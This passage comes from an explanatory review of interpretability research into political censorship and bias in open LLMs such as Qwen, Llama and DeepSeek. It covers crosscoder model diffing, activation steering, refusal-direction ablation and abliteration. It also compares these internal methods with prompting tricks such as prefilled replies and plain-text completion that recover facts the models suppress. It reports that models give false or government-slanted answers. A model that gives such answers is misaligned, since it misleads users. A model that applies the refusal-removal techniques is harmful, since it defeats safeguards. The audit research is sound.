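If both vectors have length 3, R is 0.5 and the feature belongs to both models. If the lengths are 3 and 0, R is 1 and the feature appears to belong only to model A. A researcher can then read the texts that activate the feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

### False differences and how to correct them

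A feature with a ratio of 1 may still be present in both models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this problem to the sparsity penalty in the loss and found two ways the penalty can cause it.

The first is that the charge can erase a weak feature. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and should contribute a vector of length s to one model's activations. If its decoder vector has length n, the relevant part of the loss is (s − n)² + γn, which is smallest at:

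n = s − γ/2, or zero if s is less than γ/2

With γ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model becomes 2.5, and a contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes zero. The ratio then marks the feature as unique to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

The second is that the crosscoder can split one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with decoder vectors of lengths 3 and 2 adds 3 + 2 = 5 to the loss when it fires with strength 1. Two separate features, one for each model, add 3 and 2, which is the same total, so training doesn't favour the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one feature apparently unique to the base model and an identical one apparently unique to the chat model.

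To detect these errors, they measured how well a supposedly unique feature explained each model's activations. They rescaled its contribution by whatever number β gave the best fit, and compared the results:

ν = β_base / β_chat

ν should be close to 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and close to 1 for a shared feature. The researchers calculated ν once for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, which reveals erased features, and once for the part it did rebuild, which reveals split features. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that had seemed unique to the chat model failed this check.

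They corrected this by replacing the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of activations. The new crosscoder uses a method called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer favours shorter decoder vectors, and splitting a concept in two uses up two of the allowed activations.

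The corrected crosscoder found more features that were truly specific to the chat model, and these mattered more to its behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the half of the features with the most extreme ratios closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original loss, the ratio did not help identify which features mattered, and the half with less extreme ratios did slightly better.

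About 40% of the features unique to the chat model were active mainly on the chat template. This may help explain why Qwen3.5-9B's base model refuses some questions inside the template but answers accurately when it completes plain text.

Crosscoders still tend to learn shared features rather than model-specific ones, because one shared feature helps rebuild two sets of activations. In a later post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda tested a simpler method: subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's and looking for features in the difference. This method accounted for 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

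Subtraction only makes sense when both models use the same coordinates, so it can't compare Llama with Qwen. It works well for comparing a derivative model with the model it came from, which is usually the comparison needed to check for inherited behaviour.

### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adapts the crosscoder to unrelated models by reserving some features for each model. Of the crosscoder's 131,072 features, about 5% are for model A, 5% for model B and 90% for both. A feature in A's group can't read from or contribute to model B, so its ratio is exactly 1 from the start, and nothing in the training pushes it to become shared. The crosscoder also uses the BatchTopK budget.

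Unrelated models often divide text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore matched the shortest stretches of text that started and ended at token boundaries in both models, and used the activation at the end of each stretch. They collected 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

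On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were unique to one model, the new version recovered more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it also raised more false alarms. The researchers consider this a good trade for safety checks, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't investigate a feature that the method missed.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The training used no political labels. Afterwards, Anthropic's Claude described each feature and flagged those that might matter for safety.

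The flagged features included one for Chinese Communist Party alignment in each of the two Chinese models, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for copyright refusal in GPT-OSS. Only the copyright feature surprised Jiralerspong and Bricken, so it is better evidence than the political features that the method can find something unexpected. They write that they expected to find political features because of Rager and colleagues' earlier work on forbidden topics, and the instructions to Claude listed censorship and bias among the things to flag. Anthropic's article about the research, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), nonetheless presents the Party feature as an example of an "unknown unknown", a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

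### What steering the features does

A feature's description is only a guess about what the feature does. To test these guesses, Jiralerspong and Bricken used activation steering, adding α · s · d to the residual stream, where d is the feature's decoder vector and s is the feature's highest strength in the training data. Setting α = 1 therefore adds the feature at its highest strength in that data, and a negative α suppresses it. For each feature, they varied α over sets of 30 prompts, and Claude rated how strongly the described behaviour appeared and whether the text was still coherent.

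When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, the unmodified Qwen3-8B declined to answer. Suppressing its party alignment feature led it to describe largely peaceful protests, the use of the military, and reports of civilian deaths. Amplifying the feature led it to defend the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Qwen's text stayed coherent throughout, and the corresponding vector had almost no effect on Llama. The DeepSeek model's feature worked similarly, but suppressing it did not always produce a neutral answer. With the feature suppressed, one answer about Uyghurs mentioned discrimination and criticism of government policy but also blamed extremist ideologies and separatism.

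This feature may represent a sensitive subject rather than the political position its name implies. Claude described the texts that activate it in Qwen as about human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists. When Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified the feature in questions about other countries' controversies, Qwen began to talk about the Communist Party. They take this as evidence that the feature doesn't control propaganda in general, but a feature that represents the subject of Party politics could have the same effect. If it does represent a subject, suppressing it may prevent the learned response by making Qwen less able to recognise that a question is sensitive.

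A smooth refusal scores 3 out of 5 on the rating scale and obvious propaganda scores 5, so a lower score could come from fewer refusals, less slant or both.

**American exceptionalism.** When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, the unmodified Llama suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the American exceptionalism feature set to half its natural maximum, Llama put the United States first in economic power, human rights and several other areas. Suppressing the feature had no notable effect, so the feature can produce American boasting, but there is no evidence that it shapes Llama's ordinary answers. At high strengths, the feature also made Llama change the subject, describing the United States when asked to describe China.

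Suppressing the copyright-refusal feature made GPT-OSS stop declining requests for song lyrics and passages from novels. The text it produced was mostly invented and quickly became less coherent. Amplifying the feature made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. So the feature controls whether the model refuses, but suppressing it doesn't recover the original text.

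In the Party and copyright cases, suppression changed the model's default behaviour. This is stronger evidence than amplification alone, because adding enough of almost any meaningful vector will push a model towards some subject.

### Most candidates led nowhere

The features above came from a very large number of candidates. An active feature counted as interpretable if Claude could use its description to identify, with at least 80% accuracy, the texts that activated it.

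| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Reported with clear steering effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude flagged 1,063 features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report clear steering effects for eight of them, fewer than 1%. Besides those already described, the eight include Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and a GPT-OSS feature that makes the model call itself ChatGPT. Most of the flagged features were about violence, sexual content, hacking or other general safety subjects. Many appeared in nearly the same form in both models' reserved groups, so they were probably not real differences between the models. Some political features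 also failed the steering test, including Qwen features for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, and a Llama feature for Native American history.

The researchers also scored how exclusive each feature was to one model. They used a separate linear map to translate the feature into the other model's coordinates, steered both models, and asked Claude to compare the results. All the main features got the top score, but so did features for hiking trails, leap years and building materials. The score doesn't distinguish a failed translation from a real difference between the models. In one example, Llama began to talk about floating islands while Qwen repeated broken sentences about "the user", and Claude judged the feature to be highly exclusive to Llama. When a feature gets a top score, the other model may still represent the same concept in a way that this map couldn't translate.

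The results also varied between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, with different random starting points and different numbers of reserved features. The Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the Hong Kong and Taiwan features in only two each. The features' descriptions varied too. In one run, the closest match to the Party feature covered authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones. Failing to find a feature in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the behaviour.

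### Finding out whether a feature is inherited

The two Chinese models are closely related, although Anthropic treats the second Party feature as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours in different models. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by training the base version of Qwen3-8B on outputs from its R1-0528 model. The crosscoder can't show whether the feature came from the Qwen base model or from those outputs.

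Because both models started from the same base model, their coordinates should still roughly match. A researcher could therefore take the Party feature from Qwen3-8B and use it unchanged to steer both the DeepSeek model and the Qwen base model. If it had the same effect in all three, the feature probably existed before either company's post-training. If it worked only in Qwen3-8B, the two companies' post-training probably produced similar behaviour separately. The test would need prompts both in the chat template and in plain text.

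## Where in the network is the behaviour stored?

Political behaviour is stored across multiple parts of the network. In the Chinese models that researchers have examined most closely, the middle layers seem to detect that a question is sensitive and select the kind of reply to give. Later layers spread that selection over so many components that removing a few makes little difference. Several models share this broad pattern, but the exact layers and directions differ.

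"Stored" is also a loose word. Studies that seem to disagree about where a behaviour is stored have sometimes measured different things.

### What "stored" can mean

A signal is readable at a layer if a probe can recover it from the activations there. This is weak evidence of where the signal originated, because information added at layer 12 is usually still readable at layer 30. The crosscoder that found a Party feature in Qwen3-8B used only activations from the middle of the network, so it couldn't show whether the feature also exists in earlier or later layers.

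A signal is effective at a layer if changing it there changes the answer. Ablation, steering and activation patching all test this. In patching, a researcher saves an activation from one question and inserts it at the same point while the model processes another. If an activation from a cooking question makes the model answer a question about Tiananmen that it would otherwise refuse, the activation at that point affects whether the model refuses.

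Finally, training may have changed the weights in a particular place. To find out where, a researcher can subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's, one matrix at a time:

ΔW = W_chat − W_base

A large difference between the base and post-trained models shows where post-training changed the network, but not which behaviour the change relates to, because the same training also taught the model to follow instructions and format its answers.

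These places can be far apart. Suppose that in a made-up network, layer 12 writes a signal of strength 4 whenever a question is about Tiananmen. One head in each of layers 20, 22 and 24 reads the signal and adds half of it to a refusal score. The model refuses if the score is above 3.

| Change to the network | Refusal score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Refuses |
| Remove one of the three heads | 2 + 2 = 4 | Refuses |
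| Remove the signal at layer 12 | 0 | Answers |
| Remove the signal at layer 26 | 6 | Refuses |

The signal can be decoded from layer 12 to the end, but removing it changes the behaviour only if it is removed before the three heads use it. If the base model already had the layer-12 signal, and post-training only trained the three heads to respond to it, then all the changed weights are in layers 20 to 24. Removing any one of those heads would have no visible effect, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head did nothing.

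### A worked case: Qwen3.5-9B

*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* reports three directions in Qwen3.5-9B, found using a set of 200 prompts. The first separates China-sensitive questions from others, the second separates refusing from not refusing, and the third separates deflection from a slanted answer.

These directions are consistent with the model treating each topic differently. The model should represent a Tiananmen question as sensitive and as something to refuse, and questions about Taiwan and Xi Jinping should fall on opposite sides of the third direction.

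According to the study, most of the computation of the three directions happens in the MLPs in layers 11 to 20. Layers 20 to 31 then spread the result so widely that removing single attention heads, or 600 neurons (internal units of an MLP), changed nothing. The result for single heads is what we would expect from the made-up network. The result for neurons is more limited evidence, because a model of this size typically has more than 10,000 neurons in each layer, so 600 is only about half of one per cent of the neurons in twelve layers.

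The study also compared the directions in the base and chat versions of the model and found cosines from about 0.93 down to about 0.5. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along the other, which here ranges from about 86% down to 25%. Post-training therefore seems to have kept some of the base model's mechanisms and substantially altered the rest. This agrees with the finding that the base model already refuses some requests and slants some answers when prompted with the chat template.

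But these cosines don't show where post-training changed the weights. A change at layer 5 can rotate a direction at layer 18, because layer 5's output feeds into later layers. A more direct test would be to copy the chat model's layers 11 to 20 into the base model and ask the same questions, then do the same with layers 20 to 31. If only the first transplant made the base model censor more, the important weight changes would be in the middle layers. The transplanted layers might not work well with the base model's other layers, so the test would also need to check that the model still answered ordinary questions.

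The model misclassified Kosovo as a sensitive subject, although Kosovo is not part of China's own politics. A fixed list of forbidden names would be unlikely to cause this error. A graded classifier could, because it scores how closely a question resembles sensitive ones, and arguments about Kosovo's independence share much of their vocabulary with arguments about Taiwan's. However, China does not recognise Kosovo, so the model may instead have learned an official position on it. Questions about Scotland, Catalonia and Quebec would help distinguish these explanations. With a graded classifier, the score should fall gradually as the dispute looks less like Taiwan's.

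*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up to the study of probes and ablation, reports better evidence for a graded signal in a related model. At layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, the same keyword produced different sensitivity scores depending on how the question framed it. The score alone didn't determine the response.

The Qwen3.5-9B study is a blog post written with AI help, and one reader on the forum Hacker News complained that it gave "dramatic-sounding but meaningless titles to random concepts". Its numbers may still be right, but its names for the parts of the network should carry little weight.

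### At what depth does ablation work?

In the original study, Frank removed a political direction from four models at different depths. Ablation worked best at layers 10 to 18, which Frank describes as roughly 40 to 65% of the way through the network. Earlier layers needed a stronger intervention, and later ones gave diminishing returns.

The percentages are unreliable, partly because some of the layer counts are wrong. Frank lists Qwen3-8B with 40 layers, but according to the follow-up it has 1,152 attention heads, which makes 36 layers at 32 heads per layer. Frank also lists Qwen3.5-9B with 16 layers but reports its best probe result at layer 24. The layer numbers in the blog study imply that it has at least 32. The table below uses 36 layers for Qwen3-8B and Frank's counts for the other models.

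| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading political content | Layers 10–18 as a share of depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 27 | 28–50% |
| GLM-4-9B | 40 | 12 | 25–45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 28 | 22 | 36–64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 32 | 30 | 31–56% |

Only DeepSeek's model comes close to the stated range. A safer summary is that ablation worked somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of the way through the network.

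The table also shows that the layer where a probe reads a signal best can be a poor place to change that signal. In Phi-4-mini, the probe generalised best at layer 30 of 32, where almost no layers remain to act on a change. The signal can also become readable well before the layer where ablation works best. In Qwen3-8B, probes recognised unseen questions about Tiananmen and COVID-19 perfectly by layer 3, but reached only 88% on questions about Tibet by layer 12.

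Frank's ablation is stronger than the word suggests. At strength α, what remains of the signal is:

h'·v = (1 − α)(h·v)

Setting α = 1 removes the signal completely. Frank's lowest setting in Qwen3-8B was α = 2, which leaves −1 times the original signal, and α = 8 leaves −7 times. These experiments therefore reversed the signal rather than deleting it. They are good evidence that the direction can affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the model's censorship depends on it.

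The depth result for Qwen3-8B also rests on little data. To choose a strength fairly, Frank set aside two Tiananmen prompts and, for each layer, looked for the smallest α that ended refusals. Layer 6 needed α = 8, layer 9 needed 5, and layers 12 to 24 needed only 2. Frank then tested the chosen strengths on ten other prompts, but the unedited model had refused none of them, so there were no refusals to remove.

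There is still a plausible reason why early ablation would need to be stronger. Frank's follow-up found that the measured sensitivity signal in Qwen3-8B forms at layers 15 and 16. If an edit removes an early trace of the signal at layer 6, later layers can recompute it from the words of the question.

The choice of topic mattered more than the choice of layer. A direction that Frank computed from Tiananmen questions alone reduced refusals of such questions from about 100% to zero, while a direction computed from eight topics together reduced refusals on a broader set only from 23.6% to about 18%. Qwen3-8B may therefore handle different forbidden topics partly through different directions, even if it also represents what they have in common. In the follow-up's set of 120 political prompts across fifteen categories, the model refused nine, eight of them about Tiananmen, so much of what is known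 about the location of political refusal in Qwen3-8B concerns that one event.

### Do political and safety refusals share a mechanism?

If a model refused questions about Tiananmen in the same way as requests for bomb-making instructions, the cosine between Frank's political and safety directions might be high. The table gives this cosine for five models, using the larger set of 120 prompt pairs.

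| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

In four of the five models, the directions are almost perpendicular at every depth. The fifth, GLM-4-9B, has high values in its early layers, but these mostly disappear with a broader set of political questions.

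Both directions separate kinds of prompt, whether or not the model refused them, so the low cosines don't prove that there are two separate refusal mechanisms. A model could easily represent "this is about Chinese politics" and "this is dangerous" separately and still send both to one refusal mechanism later in the network. Qwen3.5-9B, which has one direction for sensitivity and another for refusal, would fit that description.

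Evidence from abliteration suggests that refusals of harmful requests and refusals of political questions share a final step. Makers of abliterated models usually compute the refusal direction from harmful requests, yet the abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also stopped refusing political questions. If political refusal were wholly separate from harm refusal, the model should have continued to refuse them.

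Ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B may have weakened political censorship, but it didn't remove it. By Frank's own classification, 35% of 48 answers after the ablation were still political refusals, another 23% were evasions, and none was fully accurate. Frank nevertheless describes the censorship as removed, and also suggests on that basis that the two kinds of refusal interact in this model.

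### From a single head to a whole cascade

Frank's follow-up examined individual attention heads to find out which parts of the network turn a recognised topic into a refusal. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head takes information selectively from earlier tokens and adds its own output to the residual stream. The study used several tests because they give different results.

The simplest test measures how much each head's output directly raises the score of refusal words relative to the words of a normal answer. In Qwen3-8B, the head with the largest direct effect was in the last layer. This method finds heads that directly promote refusal words, but it can miss the heads that triggered the refusal.

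For a second test, Frank took Qwen3-8B's answer to a harmless matching question and measured how much less probability the model assigns to the same text after the sensitive question. Frank then used patching to measure how much of this gap one head's activation accounts for. The head is to some extent necessary if putting its activation from the harmless run into the sensitive run narrows the gap, and to some extent sufficient if the reverse swap shifts the result towards refusal.

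Among the ten heads that Frank tested this way, head 17 in layer 17 had the strongest combination of the two, though it ranked only 292nd on the direct test. On sensitive prompts this head attends to the sensitive word, while on matching harmless prompts it attends to punctuation. Heads in layers 22 and 23 attend mostly to formatting and appear to strengthen an existing signal. When Frank disabled the layer-17 head, the contributions of five of six later heads shrank.

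Frank calls the layer-17 head a gate, but that name overstates its small effect. Swapping its activation narrowed the gap by 1.13%, and the reverse swap had an effect of 0.34%. A comparison with randomised data makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the other 1,142 heads were not tested by patching, and one of them could have a larger effect.

Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B have similar heads at layer 13, also near the middle of the network. Those models made it possible to test whether disabling heads changes what the model writes. Human reviewers labelled Phi's replies to harmful requests, 33 for each edit.

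| Heads disabled in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The single gate head | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads across layers | 14 of 33 |

Ten heads in different layers had a much larger effect than seven in the same layer, and a larger effect than a bigger but less carefully chosen group. This qualifies the negative result from Qwen3.5-9B, because a decision that survives the loss of any one head may still depend on a fairly small set of heads spread across several layers. In Gemma, however, editing all the selected bands of heads still left 29 refusals out of 30, although internal measurements had shown a gate affecting two of three later heads.

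Frank's emphasis on attention and the blog study's emphasis on MLPs may both be right. Frank found that MLPs account for about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal on a varied set of prompts, and for more when all the prompts were about one topic. That figure measures direct effects on the output, while the blog study's claim is about which components compute the directions in the middle layers. The two studies also used different Qwen models, so the balance between attention and MLPs could differ between them.

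### A separate direction for skipped reasoning

Sorting prompts by what the model does with them, and not by their subject, avoids some of the confusion between topics and refusals. Cyberey and Evans sampled the first few tokens of possible replies to each prompt and gave each opening a score f, which is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the wording is mixed or unclear. The prompt's refusal score weights these by probability:

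refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

If 70% of the probability goes to refusals, 20% to compliant openings and 10% to unclear ones, the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers used these scores to weight the average activations of refused and answered prompts. They then computed a candidate direction at each layer and chose the one that best tracked refusal on new prompts, leaving out the layers nearest the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against the chosen direction cut the average probability of refusing harmful requests on one benchmark from 0.91 to 0.06.

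The researchers then studied three models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's outputs. Like DeepSeek-R1-70B, these models sometimes leave the space for reasoning empty. The researchers compared how often the models did this with how often they refused.

| Distilled Qwen model | Type of prompt | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | China-sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
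| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 7B | China-sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 32B | China-sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The 7B model skipped its reasoning in 97% of its refusals on sensitive prompts, compared with 19% of its refusals on harmful ones. This difference is stronger evidence that the model processes the two kinds of refusal separately than its low cosine is, because it concerns what the model does and not only how it represents the subject.

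For about 44% of the sensitive prompts, the 7B model skipped its reasoning but answered without a refusal phrase. These answers often followed the Chinese government's position, particularly on sovereignty. A refusal direction computed from stock phrases would not detect these answers.

Cyberey and Evans therefore looked for a second direction. After the marker that opens the reasoning, a single line break usually leads to normal reasoning and a double one ends it. They subtracted the probability of a single break from that of a double break to get a score from −1 to 1, without sampling or phrase matching. Weighting activations by this score produced a direction that tracked skipped reasoning more closely than the first direction tracked refusal. Steering the 7B model against the second direction made reasoning more likely, and the model could then explain why Tiananmen is a taboo subject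 in China.

This result also shows that the model decides whether to reason at the opening marker, before it generates any text. Frank's follow-up similarly found that, in Qwen3-8B, the push towards refusal was already present at the last token of the prompt. A researcher who records activations only during the answer would see the decision's effects more clearly than the decision itself.

### Where left-right leaning sits

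Work on American politics began with attention heads. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) probed the heads across the layers of three open models, using lawmakers' votes to measure ideology. They found that liberal and conservative perspectives vary along lines in activation space, with similar perspectives close together.

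Later studies of Llama models with about eight billion parameters broadly agree on where the signal first appears. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single left-right axis can mix up different political concepts, so they probed several dimensions separately. They found that in Llama3-8B the probes' accuracy began to rise at about the fifth layer and was high from the middle layers onwards.

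Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam used a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, and scored the probes by AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC stayed between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that.

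But *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found its best probe much later in Llama-3.1-8B, at head 19 of layer 30, with an accuracy of 0.90. The two results are compatible because Tam probed the residual stream, which accumulates the output of all earlier layers, while a probe on a head reads only that head's output. A head in layer 30 can read a political signal that has been in the stream since layer 14 and write it again.

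The head-based study steered the model by changing 256 heads at once, a quarter of the total, and moved its answers to a political questionnaire towards the chosen ideology. This shows that the selected heads can jointly control the answers, but changing so many at once gives little evidence about which of them matter. Steering also made the model refuse to give valid answers more often in languages other than English.

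Tam changed the residual stream at layer 18, early enough for later layers to act on the change. At that layer, a simple difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations gave an AUC of 0.715, while the trained probe reached 0.945. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension.

The gap could also arise with a single political dimension. For example, Republican and Democratic tweets might differ by 1 unit on each of two axes, while unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first axis and 5 on the second. The difference of means weights both axes equally, so it picks up most of the noise. If the distributions are normal, its AUC is about 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the first axis alone. A trained probe learns to ignore the noisy axis. Much of the research on refusal uses difference-of-means directions, and may therefore miss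 a clear signal.

Steering along Tam's probe direction changed many completions. For "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for universal coverage and a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Steering also affected answers to some questions with no obvious politics. When asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin and Portland after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right. Advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

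Steering did not always move the model in the expected direction. When steered to the right, the model opposed repealing Obamacare, citing medical charities. When steered to the left, it called enlarging the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy and attributed the words to Barack Obama. Tam tested 150 prompts but reports only recurring patterns with examples, so it is hard to say how often steering worked as intended.

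Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral, either. The completion for Medicare for All became "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and two others still leaned left. Tam suggests the leaning may be spread across the weights, one direction may not capture all of it, or later layers may rebuild what the edit removed at layer 18.

A more basic reason may be that the probe learned only to recognise which party's politician wrote a tweet. A model needs that ability to understand political text, whatever its own leaning, just as an uncensored model needs to recognise a question about Tiananmen. Adding enough of the direction for recognising partisan language can also make the model produce such language, but its default leaning on healthcare could come from somewhere else. To look for that source, a researcher could sort ordinary policy questions by how far left or right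 the model's own answers fall, as Cyberey and Evans did for refusals, and compute the direction from those.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into a long list of features, as a crosscoder does for two models. Five of the ten features with the most weight in separating the parties at layer 18 had clear political content. One responded to Republican complaints about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and another to Democratic language about voting rights. So even a direction that works as one left-right axis appears to combine separate subjects.

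### How far a map of one model applies to another

Findings about depth generalise best across models. In Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma, political or refusal signals form before or around the middle of the network, and changes there can affect later computation. This is partly expected of any transformer, because it has to combine the words of a question before it can identify the subject, and it needs some remaining layers to turn a decision into text.

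Frank's follow-up screened nine more models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads in each, but in different places. Swapping the best candidate's activation accounted for between 1.0% (Mistral-7B) and 4.7% (GLM-Z1-9B) of the gap. Frank did not test whether later heads depend on these candidates, so the candidates may not play the same role as the head in Qwen3-8B. In each of four pairs of models from the same generation, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model. Searching for one decisive head is therefore likely to become less useful as models grow.

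A derivative model is a more promising case, because a direction found in its parent may still work at the same layer. Distillation can complicate this. DeepSeek's small R1 models started from Qwen's weights but most likely learned to skip their reasoning from R1's outputs, so probing the Qwen parent would not locate that behaviour.

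## Do internal methods find more than questioning does?

Internal methods have so far found little that careful questioning misses. On censored Qwen models, the best prompting methods recovered at least as many suppressed facts as activation steering did, and tests on models with planted behaviours mostly had similar results. Reading activations is more useful for checking many answers with little compute, and for suggesting subjects nobody had thought to ask about.

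Careful questioning of an open-weight model includes changing the text around the question. Someone who runs the model controls its entire input, so they can leave out the chat template, write the first words of the reply, or fill the prompt with earlier exchanges, all without looking at activations.

### Ninety questions that Qwen often answers falsely

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compared internal methods with questioning on two censored models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The second model is smaller, also accepts images, and always reasons before it answers.

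The researchers chose 12 subjects that China censors, including Falun Gong, Hong Kong and COVID-19, and had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each. Qwen3-32B answered all 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (false) to 100 (correct). The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They tuned their methods on 10 of these questions and tested them on the other 90.

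This selection favoured false answers over refusals. A refusal scored 50, so a question that Qwen always refused would average 50, while one that it answered falsely four times and correctly once would average 20 and be more likely to make the list. The researchers preferred questions that drew false answers because they expected refusal removal to lift most of the censorship from questions that the model always refused. In the final test, the unmodified Qwen3-32B refused only 6% of the time. The results therefore show how well each method works against false answers, but are weak evidence of how often Qwen gives them in general.

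The researchers graded the replies against a list of facts for each question. To build the lists, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, and other models split its answers into separate claims and checked them. To be included, a claim had to appear in at least three answers. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. Gemini 3 Flash then recorded whether each Qwen reply stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten replies to a question stated it than contradicted it.

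| Method | Access needed | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question | Prompt | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be truthful | Prompt | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| First words of the reply supplied | Prompt | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Prompt | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Plain text completion | Prompt | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Activation steering | Activations | 84.9% | 39.5% |
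| Refusal removal | Weights | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty data | Weights | 77.3% | 73.2% |

For plain text completion, the researchers dropped the chat template and placed the question in a document that led up to a factual answer. The worked examples were 16 questions about common misconceptions, with correct answers that the same model had written earlier. In the honesty data conversations, a user asks whether the assistant's last reply was honest and the assistant answers truthfully. For steering, the researchers added a difference-of-means direction that separated instructions to be accurate from instructions to be inaccurate.

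On the larger model, four methods finished within one percentage point of each other, which is less than their margins of error. Their ranking is therefore not meaningful, but steering showed no advantage over a longer prompt. On the smaller model, steering added 13 points, worked examples 23 and text completion 34. Fine-tuning added the most, at 47 points. It requires access to the weights but no knowledge of how the model works inside.

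The worked examples may have helped by making the prompt longer rather than by what they showed. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made the answers noticeably more honest, which suggests that the censorship is weaker later in a long conversation. The benefit of the worked examples shrank when the researchers increased their number from 16 to 32.

Removing refusals affected the two models differently. In the smaller one, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but replies that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. If removing refusals doesn't otherwise change the answers, the formula used earlier for the abliterated Qwen3.5 gives 45.4 / (1 − 0.176), or about 55%, close to the measured 57.8%. In the larger model, contradictions fell from 36.6% to 23.4%, so the answers themselves must have changed. The makers of these edited models had also fine-tuned them lightly to repair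 damage, which may have contributed.

The two best prompting methods also worked on much larger models. With worked examples, the share of facts recovered from DeepSeek-R1-0528 rose from 26% to 92%. Text completion raised the share from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers didn't try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size. No method eliminated false answers in any model.

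### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

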